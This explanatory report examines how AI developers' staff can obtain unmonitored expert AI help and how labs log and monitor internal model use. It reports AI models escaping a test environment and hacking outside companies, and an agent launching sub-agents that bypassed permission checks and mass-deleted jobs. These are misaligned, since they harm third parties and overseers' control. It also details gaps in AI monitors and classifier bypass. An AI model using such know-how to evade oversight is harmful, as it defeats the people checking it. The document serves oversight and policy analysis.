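# Unmonitored sources of expert AI help available to AI lab staff

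## What public users are subject to and lab staff can do without

Large language models now give competent help with programming, biology, chemistry, law and most other skilled work. The companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, offer them to the public as hosted services. Users send prompts (questions or instructions) to a model running on computers the provider controls, and the model answers. Because every exchange passes through those computers, the provider can decline a request, block an answer, keep a record and close an account. The measures that limit what a public user can get from a model are usually called safeguards, and they consist of refusal training, blocking classifiers and account enforcement.

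People who work at AI developers can get the same or sometimes better help in other ways. Some of them use versions of a model without refusals, or models that the public will not get for weeks, if ever. Like anyone else, they can also download a free model and run it at home, or open a private account with another company. Each route avoids a different part of the safeguards that apply to public users. This matters because staff, unlike most public users, have authorised access to a developer's code, offices and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

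### A question's path through a hosted service

A member of the public who asks a chatbot for help with a dangerous pathogen first has to get past the model's own training. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, developers commonly train a model on examples of requests it should decline, then reinforce the behaviour with feedback from people or other models. This training changes how the model responds but leaves its underlying capabilities in place. It also holds better in some models than in others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests built to get round refusals on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

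The next layer is a classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and flags or blocks prohibited content. The provider runs it alongside the main model, fast enough to stop an answer before the user receives it. Getting past this layer can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge against an earlier version of the classifiers, in which 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them answered all eight, taking about 50 hours each on average. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Claude Fable 5 now hands certain requests to an older, less capable model instead of blocking them. In ChatGPT, the user typically sees a warning or gets no answer, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services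 for individuals*.

Meanwhile, the service logs the exchange, keeping a record of the prompt and the answer. Logged exchanges are not necessarily reviewed, meaning read by a person or a program. Automated review after the event, called offline monitoring, cannot block anything, but it can raise an alarm. It can also use classifiers that are too large and slow for a live conversation, and it can detect patterns that are not visible in any single message.

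If the automated system flags the pathogen question, trained staff at the provider read it in context. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) states that reviewers may then dismiss the flag, escalate the case for closer investigation, or ban the account and any others the same person holds. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can also cut off individual users of other businesses' products built on its models for suspicious biology or chemistry activity.

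Referral to the police is the last and rarest step. OpenAI says it notifies police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. US and Canadian law permit emergency disclosure to officials but don't require it, so the decision is largely the provider's, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a legal article on serious online threats.

One real account went through nearly all of these steps, as O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described in a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge. In June 2025 an automated system detected the future perpetrator's ChatGPT account, human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned it. The reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, so they did not tell the police. After the attack, OpenAI found that the same person had used a second account. It has since loosened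 its criteria for police referrals and says it would refer the first account if it came up today.

The provider runs all of these steps, and the user's employer has no part in them. OpenAI writes that most enforcement stays between OpenAI and the user. The outsiders it says it might contact are the police, parents and, in a planned feature, a person the user has nominated.

### Insiders and their sources of help

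An insider is anyone, including a contractor, with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or information, whether or not they mean harm. Insider controls limit, record or investigate what an organisation's own people do. Examples are access permissions and the logging of internal tools. These controls address a different concern from safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) lists the harms a malicious insider with a powerful internal model could cause: sabotage of the company's research, theft of model weights, and direct misuse of the model, such as for a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.

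Some of the help available to insiders comes from the developer's own internal models. These include helpful-only models, which are versions without trained refusals. Developers make them for research and capability testing, because they cannot measure a model's knowledge of weapons if it keeps refusing to answer. Access rules for these versions differ between companies.

A pre-release model is one that staff use before the public can. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. An internal-only model is one that the developer uses but does not plan to release. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic has such a model, known as Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5. The categories overlap, since a pre-release model can also have a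 helpful-only version, as Mythos Preview did.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why companies accept fewer restrictions on internal use. A company controls the environment and the users are its employees, so it tolerates more risk in return for better performance. Some staff can change a model's standing instructions. Some outside customers are also exempt from certain restrictions. Anthropic's 2025 report describes customers who use models without the real-time classifiers after the company has manually vetted those customers.

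The other sources are outside the company. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so it can run on a private machine without a provider. A personal account is any AI provider account that the employer neither issues nor manages, including a relative's.

### What "unmonitored" can mean

People call an exchange with an AI model unmonitored when nothing blocks the answer, nothing records the exchange, or the employer cannot see the record. An exchange often meets one of these conditions but not the others. A helpful-only model on a company server will answer almost anything, yet the company may hold a complete transcript. On a personal account, the provider's refusals and classifiers apply and the provider has the conversation on file, but the employer knows nothing about it. With an open-weight model at home, nothing may block the answer or record the exchange,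 and if the software does save the chat, the employer cannot see it.

Blocking, recording and review are easily confused even within one system, as happened at Anthropic. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording flags or sending them to reviewers.

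For eleven months, nothing blocked the contractors' exchanges and nobody reviewed them. Anthropic could check them afterwards only because the raw transcripts survived. It ran another model, Claude Sonnet 5, over everything the contractors had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately probe a model for dangerous answers. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

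The table below sets the sources side by side. "Varies" marks an entry that depends on the company.

| Source | Refusals | Classifiers | Who holds a record | Can the employer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | None, by design | Varies | The employer, if it logs internal use (varies) | Yes, if a log exists (varies) |
| Pre-release model | Varies, and may change between test versions | Varies | The employer, if it logs internal use (varies) | Yes, if a log exists (varies) |
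| Internal-only model | Varies | Varies | The employer, if it logs internal use (varies) | Yes, if a log exists (varies) |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Those in the downloaded version, under the control of whoever runs it | None, unless that person adds one | Only that person, if the software saves chats | No |
| Personal account | As for any public user | As for any public user | The outside provider | No |

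"Varies" appears repeatedly in the upper rows because companies differ and because they publish little. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes "universal monitoring of full trajectories" for internal work with Astra and similar models, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of a model's reasoning and actions. This is a strong commitment, but the surrounding text presents it mainly as protection against model misbehavior, and a system designed for that purpose may do little to monitor the person giving the model instructions. Outsiders cannot assume that developers log all internal interactions or search those logs for unusual patterns. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in confidence, whether they do each of these things.

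### One engineering question, asked five ways

An engineer at an AI developer might have a dull problem to solve. A nightly job that copies large files between two storage systems keeps failing partway through, and the engineer wants to know how to make it resume where it stopped instead of starting again. Any current model can help, and each will give much the same advice.

A helpful-only model would answer the engineer's question, but an ordinary model would too, because the question gives it no reason to refuse. If the company logs internal use, it would have the text of the exchange and could probably tie it to the engineer's login. A pre-release model might give a slightly better answer and would leave a similar log entry. At OpenAI, the monitoring system would process the exchange as well if the model were of the Astra class. The employer would also hold any record of an exchange with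 an internal-only model.

When an engineer runs an open-weight model on a home computer, the question stays on that computer. The software may save the chat to disk, but no company has a copy.

The personal account leaves a record with the outside provider under the account holder's name, which is the spouse's if the engineer borrowed a spouse's login. The employer has no ordinary way to request the conversation. OpenAI's policy on government requests for user data (2026) allows it to release information to governments only under valid legal process (a warrant, subpoena or court order) or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The policy does not cover requests from civil litigants, such as an employer suing a former employee. Anthropic likewise handles requests from law enforcement and governments for conversation content, other account records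 or emergency disclosure.

### Why an insider's questions look like work

Almost everyone who asks for help with a failing copy job has an innocent reason for copying the files. An insider preparing to take files without permission could ask the same question in the same words, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the text. The same is true of questions about storage permissions, unfamiliar code or the terms of an employment contract.

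Public safeguards sort requests largely by subject. In 2025 the real-time classifiers described in Anthropic's report targeted only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had designed them around a person with a basic scientific education who would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it acknowledged that protection was weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. An insider who already has a login, a badge and a working knowledge of the codebase may need only one or two answers, on matters that no usage policy prohibits.

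The list of sensitive subjects has grown since then. Axios reported that Fable 5 reroutes certain requests on hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Its classifiers also flag requests about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a news item on the release. Because lab employees do that work all day, such a classifier would flag them constantly and reveal almost nothing about their intentions. Developers already relax such restrictions for some users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards.

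Ordinary questions sometimes trigger public safeguards. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might pause legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. But these pauses are false alarms, which honest and dishonest engineers are equally likely to cause.

Refusals and classifiers still matter for the insider who wants help with a pathogen or an attack on a hardened network, because a helpful-only model offers help that a public account is built to withhold. Their absence changes little for everyday questions, which are much more common. Only context could make such a question suspicious, such as whether the copy job exists, whether it falls within the engineer's duties, and what else the engineer opened that week. The employer has that context, but it doesn't see the question if the engineer asks at home or through a personal account.

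## Internal models without public safeguards

By the time a developer releases a model, its staff have usually worked with several versions of it. For hard work on an unremarkable subject, such as tracing a fault through a large codebase, a stronger version helps an insider more than one without refusals.

### Where the versions come from

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, while training it. According to Delaney and colleagues, some snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview were helpful-only. Anthropic used one in a trial of how much AI help improves people's virology protocols, and compared it with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and with no AI. Anthropic also tested helpful-only versions on evading safeguards and on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion) to find out what the model could do without its refusals.

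A developer can also give staff the same model it sells, but with the classifiers off. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5 but fewer classifiers, shows how much difference this can make. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.8 on hacking tests because it passes hacking requests to that model. Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

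Testers have reason to leave classifiers off when they want to see how a model itself behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without authorisation, and classifiers would have hidden this behaviour by blocking it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models, in scenarios where every action was simulated.

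Staff also work with unfinished models. Developers spend the weeks or months before a release testing and evaluating a model and fixing the problems they find, and its safeguards may also be unfinished during that time. Anthropic kept its Mythos-level model from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready, so its staff were using a model of that strength before the public version's safeguards existed.

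Other models are never released. Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay by a member of Delaney's team, mentions internal models that help with AI research, look for anomalies or check other models for dangerous behaviour. None of these jobs requires weak refusals, so an internal-only model may refuse as much as a public one does. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because their competitors would benefit.

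Developers also train some models further to make them better at sensitive work or more willing to help with it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Cyber extra training in hacking and fewer restrictions, while GPT-5.5 Cyber is mainly more permissive. Both are for defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do, and OpenAI also offers them to vetted outsiders. For biology, a developer may train a version on specialised data to learn how dangerous the model could become if someone else did the same. This test is most useful before an open-weight release, because the developer cannot recall the weights afterwards.

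Safety researchers build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour. A model trained to cheat makes an unattractive assistant, but small research variants of every kind can escape attention. As *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out, a company may never evaluate the dangers of a variant it doesn't plan to release.

### How far ahead of the public they run

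The best-documented interval is the six weeks in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview before announcing it on 7 April 2026. Anthropic published the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, the same day. Most people waited longer, because Anthropic opened the model only to a small group of cybersecurity partners in April. It was not planning a general release at the time, on the grounds that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself.

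Delaney and colleagues also give figures for two older models. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. For GPT-5 they cite three weeks, but that is how long the outside evaluator METR had access before release, and OpenAI's staff may have had the model for longer. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the internal-only period has shortened, but the evidence is thin because the figures measure different things.

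Delaying a release for safety reasons protects the public from a model that is not ready, but it also extends the time in which only the developer's staff have it. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI found that it could not rule out hacking abilities at the level it calls Critical, and it increased testing of its safeguards and security. Axios reported that the company was slowing the release.

Model 2 is the clearest case of a stronger model with no release date. Anthropic described it in a risk report published on 14 August 2026, which covered the period up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), quotes the company as saying that the improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, generating data and longer autonomous tasks. The report also mentions Model 1, which is broadly similar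 to Mythos 5 and which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely, even internally.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On Anthropic's general capability index, it scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to roughly a month of progress. The Next Web notes that the index has wide error bars. The gap was larger on CoBench, a test in which models diagnose the causes of real problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, Mythos 5 50.3%, and Mythos Preview 54.8%. All three scores come from a harder-than-usual set because Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably.

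CoBench is more informative than a general index about the help insiders could get, because it covers the developer's own technical problems, which employees are likely to ask about. A general index averages over many subjects unrelated to the company. However, the scores are from July, and Anthropic has since released newer models, so Model 2's lead over public models may have disappeared.

More recent evidence suggests that a gap remains, though nobody has published a measurement of it. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources, more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates, said that internal tests had shown the models to be difficult or impossible to control,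 and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

Statements from unnamed employees are weak evidence for the size of a gap, particularly when many of them are worried about the models and want others to worry too. But the mathematical results Mills mentions are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs. So at least some people inside these companies have had expert help that no outside customer could buy at the time.

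### A break-in test with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published a test that gives some idea of what current models can do when their safeguards don't block them. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had models try to break into it without human help. Its earlier practice networks had contained a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted route.

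The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The institute ran three OpenAI models against the network.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
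|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the test to hold for much longer. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had reported as recently as April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a far easier exercise, an attack on a small and weakly defended network.

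The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical for hacking. A model reaches that level under OpenAI's rules if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the main caveats. The network was a simulation with no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the public should not expect the same results from the version they can use.

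These caveats affect an insider differently from an outside attacker. A developer's real network has people defending it, so the test is a poor guide to what would happen there. The head start matters less for an insider, who already has a login and some knowledge of the systems.

The test does not measure how much the missing safeguards contributed, since the institute says its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Astra's high refusal rate in OpenAI's own tests and the effect of Fable 5's classifiers suggest that safeguards would have made a large difference. Someone with access to an unrestricted version would face neither the refusals nor the classifiers. At $168 a run, cost would not be much of an obstacle either, so the main limit on misuse is who has access.

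### Who may use them

Companies have published little about the safeguards on their internal models. The most direct evidence comes from a survey that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sent to OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025. The institute asked what safeguards each company requires when it deploys a model widely among its own staff. Two companies said that they give access to helpful-only models only for a limited time, and only to staff who apply with a legitimate research need. One also reported live safeguards against misuse, and the other reported keeping logs.

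This rule is sensible and fits the purposes that helpful-only models serve. For example, a researcher's access can end when a virology trial does. But the companies chose their answers from a list of options written by the institute, and those answers do not show how many people have access at a given time, how long it lasts or how often applications are rejected. The survey also predates Mythos Preview and Astra.

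The rule is also limited to helpful-only models. Staff may use a pre-release model with ordinary refusals, or an internal-only model such as Model 2, without applying. According to thezvi, Anthropic introduced Model 2 gradually, starting in parts of the company with better controls. Thezvi also says the review before this deployment was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people and others involved. The Next Web adds that Model 2 had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

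Outside vendors, not Anthropic, checked the contractors who used Anthropic's feedback platforms during the eleven months without biological classifiers. Many of those vendors had no screening that could stop someone who wanted to build a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026.

Some contractors also used the same platforms to reach models outside their assigned work. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a working credential, and Anthropic confirmed it. For about two weeks, the models they reached with it included Mythos Preview, without classifiers to block biological questions. Anthropic had opened that model only to a small group of partners. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning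 about it, and it says that nobody took model weights or reached customer data.

Counting the people with access would be a reasonable start. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators, in confidence, how many employees and contractors can use versions with reduced safety filters, and the criteria for granting access. They would keep this information out of public reports because a malicious insider could learn from it. That concern is fair for the criteria but less persuasive for the headcount. Publishing the headcount would reveal little about how to get access, and outsiders would learn whether "restricted" means twenty people or two thousand.

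### The dispute over keeping them

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the labs often have not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan thought that running models with their hacking safeguards off might have contributed to recent security incidents, though he did not say which ones. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release do not always represent how those companies have used the model.

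OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed testing models without safeguards. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled its safeguards for that test. Claude models hacked three companies during testing without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to public versions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the missing safeguards as intentional and attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment.

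These incidents are good evidence that developers run powerful models without safeguards and that the models can do real damage. They are much weaker evidence about insiders, because in each case the model went beyond its task and attacked a real target without anyone at the company asking it to.

Some evidence also supports Chan's point about testing. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, one company said outside safety tests took place only after it had deployed a model widely among its staff, while another said it completed them beforehand. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues. A day is enough to run automated tests, but it leaves little time for outside experts to examine a model or for anyone to notice subtle problems.

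Developers argue that they need unrestricted models mainly to measure what their models can do. Without them, neither OpenAI nor the AI Security Institute could have established that Astra belongs in the Critical category, and the company would have had less reason to strengthen its protections before the release. Defenders also need permissive models, since an ordinary model may refuse to examine the flaw they are trying to fix.

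This argument justifies unrestricted versions for testing and for a limited number of specialists, but not for everyone who writes code or handles documents. The two companies that reported time-limited access seem to agree. Models that keep their refusals but are much more capable than public ones are a harder case. Developers want staff to use them widely because they increase productivity, and requiring each person to apply with a research need would defeat that purpose.

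Delaney and colleagues propose that, for both kinds, a developer should be able to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI already makes possible. By this standard, an old helpful-only model may be harmless if [open-weight models](#) have caught up with it, while a new one needs strong justification. Anthropic's recent models seem to need such justification, since the company believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced malicious groups.

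*Closing the AI Security Gap* asks for stronger security around any internal model that is riskier than the company's best public one. Its author puts current security at the leading companies at about the third of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not the intelligence services of major states. Protection against insiders may be weaker than this rating implies. Delaney and colleagues quote a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said its security standard was not designed to handle sophisticated insiders.

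An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if the model is never released. When OpenAI answered the 2025 survey, it pointed to this rule and said it had no models at that level. It has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, so the rule now applies to the people who work with the model inside the company. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written before Astra, criticized OpenAI for giving few details about the extra safeguards.

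## How much internal use is logged, reviewed and disclosed

When staff use a model without public safeguards, the company's own records are the main way to find out what they did with it. Anthropic has published more about such records than its competitors have. Its risk reports for February and August 2026 describe how AI monitors search transcripts of internal use and a few researchers read some of the results. Anthropic built most of this system to detect misbehavior by models, and it is less suited to detecting misbehavior by employees.

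### From a command to a human reader

The steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, when staff used Claude Opus 4.6 more than any other model. Many used it through Claude Code, a program that lets the model edit files and run commands on a person's behalf. The program usually shows the user any command they have not already allowed before running it. Anthropic considered this a weak check because almost every command is harmless and people stop looking closely.

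An offline monitor later reads a sample of the edits and commands, along with the steps that led to them. In February, the monitor was another Claude model, Opus 4.5, and it covered more than 90% of employees. It looked for misaligned actions, in which a model does something harmful that its developer did not intend.

The monitor raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discarded the common kinds of false alarm, and a tool running on the same model summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher in AI control, which studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy model can do, read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

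Reading one full transcript for every 500 alarms may be enough, because most of the alarms were probably false and the summaries covered many more transcripts than the researcher could read in full. But the arrangement depends heavily on the filter in the middle, which Anthropic had not tested.

In Anthropic's tests, the first monitor flagged 91% of 187 artificial transcripts containing subtle attacks, all 37 in a simpler set from the AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 supplied by other researchers. It also flagged all five real transcripts that staff had edited to include malicious actions. These figures do not measure the chance that an attack would reach a human reader, because the filter can still discard a transcript that the monitor has flagged. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not tested the system from end to end.

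If the researcher finds something strange, staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. Anthropic said a major problem was more likely to get a well-staffed investigation than a rare failure with no clear path to catastrophe. It had not measured how well these investigations work. It expected them to catch blatant misbehaviour by a model, but thought they might miss subtler cases that lack decisive evidence.

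### February and August compared

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on internal monitoring that covers tests of the monitors, measures that block actions before they happen, and the system's limitations. A security blog's discussion of the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the main figures. Anthropic had moved to newer monitors and was sending more transcripts to human readers, while a second stage still removed false alarms.

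| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models used as monitors | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 |
| Coverage | A sample of coding agents' actions, for more than nine in ten employees | Broad for common coding agents, partial elsewhere |
| Full transcripts read by people | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |
| Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models | Very low but not negligible | Low |

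Internal use was also growing as the figure rose from 20 to 50. By April, Anthropic had concluded that its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that traditional access control and monitoring were not built for. Without the total number of transcripts in each period, nobody outside the company can tell whether people were reading a larger or smaller share.

The change in the risk rating is also weak evidence of whether monitoring got better or worse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because the summer's hacking incidents had made it less certain. Senior people at the company disagreed about the decision. According to the security blog, all the incidents behind the change occurred in traffic that the monitors sampled only lightly.

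A staff member at METR, an outside evaluator, spent three weeks in February and March attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with Mythos Preview on 7 April, also discussed adversarial testing. Three days later, Anthropic amended it to clarify that this testing had covered one key component, not the full system.

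The August report also describes an incident involving an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging. According to the security blog, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks. Nothing in the account suggests that the employee meant harm. But an employee who did would also have left no monitoring record, and staff would be less likely to notice theft than a mass deletion.

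On 31 August Anthropic said it had since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It was also building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These controls may also hinder a dishonest employee, but Anthropic has not presented them as a defence against one.

### What the monitors would show about a person

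An engineer who intends to take confidential documents to a competitor might have a coding agent gather them into one folder. If Anthropic logged the session, the log would contain the request and the agent's commands, and security staff could presumably connect both to the engineer. Whether anyone opened the log would depend on what the monitor was designed to detect.

In February, Anthropic defined the danger as a model that exploits, manipulates or tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions on its own initiative. That definition does not cover an agent that follows a plausible instruction from an authorised user.

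The August definition is wider. As thezvi quotes it, misalignment includes anything in a model's processing that could influence its output and that a reasonable, fully informed person would consider unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. An agent that identifies a request as theft and helps anyway is misaligned by this standard, but one that classifies the same request as tidying up documents is not. An insider's requests usually look like work, so the agent will often have no evidence of wrongdoing.

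The monitor might still raise an alarm, because a command that gathers restricted files looks much the same whether the idea came from the model or from the engineer. However, one of the two monitors in use by August read only the model's output. That is a reasonable way to study a model's conduct, but it leaves out the prompt, which is often the best evidence of what the person wanted.

An alarm would then have to pass the filter and reach a researcher who decides whether a model misbehaved. In this case the model did what its user asked, so a researcher looking for a disloyal model could reasonably dismiss the alarm. The February test figures don't show how often this would happen, because they measured how well the monitor caught harmful actions by a model. A test of insider detection would need transcripts in which an employee misuses a model that is itself behaving well.

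The approval step doesn't help either, because it relies on the engineer to catch the agent doing something wrong, and here the engineer would be approving their own plan.

Other parts of Anthropic's system suit the problem better. Its security team monitors activity on the company's servers and employees' machines, using tools designed mainly to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders. These tools could detect the documents being moved whether the engineer had help from Claude, from another company's model or from nobody. Automated systems also screen much of the internal traffic for particular kinds of misuse, such as work on biological weapons. A person and a Claude model both review each code change before it enters a shared codebase, and part of the automated review compares the change's stated purpose with its actual effect, which works equally well when a dishonest person wrote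 the change.

Anthropic therefore has one set of tools that checks conversations mainly for model misbehavior and another that monitors computers for employee misconduct. An investigator would want to see the records from both. A security tool might show that someone opened 300 documents without showing why. If the engineer asked a model for help with a folder of documents, the transcript might include the request but not reveal that the engineer had no legitimate reason to open them.

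### Anthropic's plan for human insiders

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects with target dates, includes the goal of "moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state" for internal AI development. The company wants to keep complete, central records of its critical development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

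The target date is 1 January 2027. When Anthropic updated the roadmap on 19 October 2026, it retired its internal red-teaming goal as completed ahead of schedule but still listed this one as open. The roadmap does not say how much of the work was finished.

Even if Anthropic meets the date, the goal may not cover everything that staff ask a model. It applies to "critical AI development activities", which clearly include training a model and changing its code. It is less clear whether they include asking about an employment contract or an unfamiliar file format.

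Anthropic has begun attaching digital signatures to everything its models produce for internal use, as part of an effort to verify that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The signatures have already exposed one rare and harmless fault. They are meant to protect against tampering and don't record why someone wanted an answer, but if Anthropic can sign every internal answer, it can probably also keep a copy of each one.

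Anthropic's public roadmap omits some details, partly to keep attackers from learning too much about current protections. All full-time employees receive the complete version. Sharing it with them is a sensible way to get hundreds of people to work towards shared goals and notice when the company falls behind. It also means that staff know the company's plans, so the controls have to work on people who know about them.

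In 2025, before the roadmap appeared, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler argued that AI companies should log and monitor all internal use of their models. He was mainly concerned about models that might deceive the people relying on them. Anthropic's goal also covers human insiders, but it may cover less internal use because it is restricted to critical activities.

The best argument for a complete log is that nobody knows in advance what they will need to look for. When a new concern arises, a company that stored every transcript can search all of them, including the many it never reviewed, rather than a sample that leaves out most of the evidence.

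Logs of internal use can capture customers' private data, which staff sometimes work with, and Anthropic gave privacy as one reason for the exceptions to its monitoring in February. A complete archive of researchers' questions would also reveal a lot about a company's unreleased work, so the archive would need protection. These are good reasons to restrict who can read the logs and how long the company keeps them, but weaker reasons to keep no logs at all, at least for the most capable models.

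### What the contractor transcripts made possible

Anthropic's human feedback platforms ran without biological classifiers for eleven months, and this is the best available example of a log being useful long after the event. According to The Next Web, most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models and were not limited to rating a fixed set of answers.

Anthropic published its February report in the middle of this period without noticing the problem. It had not assessed the feedback platforms because it had not thought of them as a source of risk. It has since raised its risk rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

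The setting that switched off the blocking had also stopped the flags, which helps explain why the failure lasted so long. Reviewers receive no flags when a classifier is working and finds nothing, or when a setting stops it from recording anything. A company can tell the two apart only by checking that the system is running, for example by sending it a test message that it should catch.

Unlike Anthropic's routine monitoring of agents, the later review focused on what people had written. Staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that neither red-teaming nor Anthropic's own teams accounted for, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations covered subjects with both legitimate and harmful uses.

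Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and someone building a biological weapon would need help repeatedly over weeks. That reasoning is persuasive for weapons but much less reassuring for theft or sabotage, where a short exchange may be enough.

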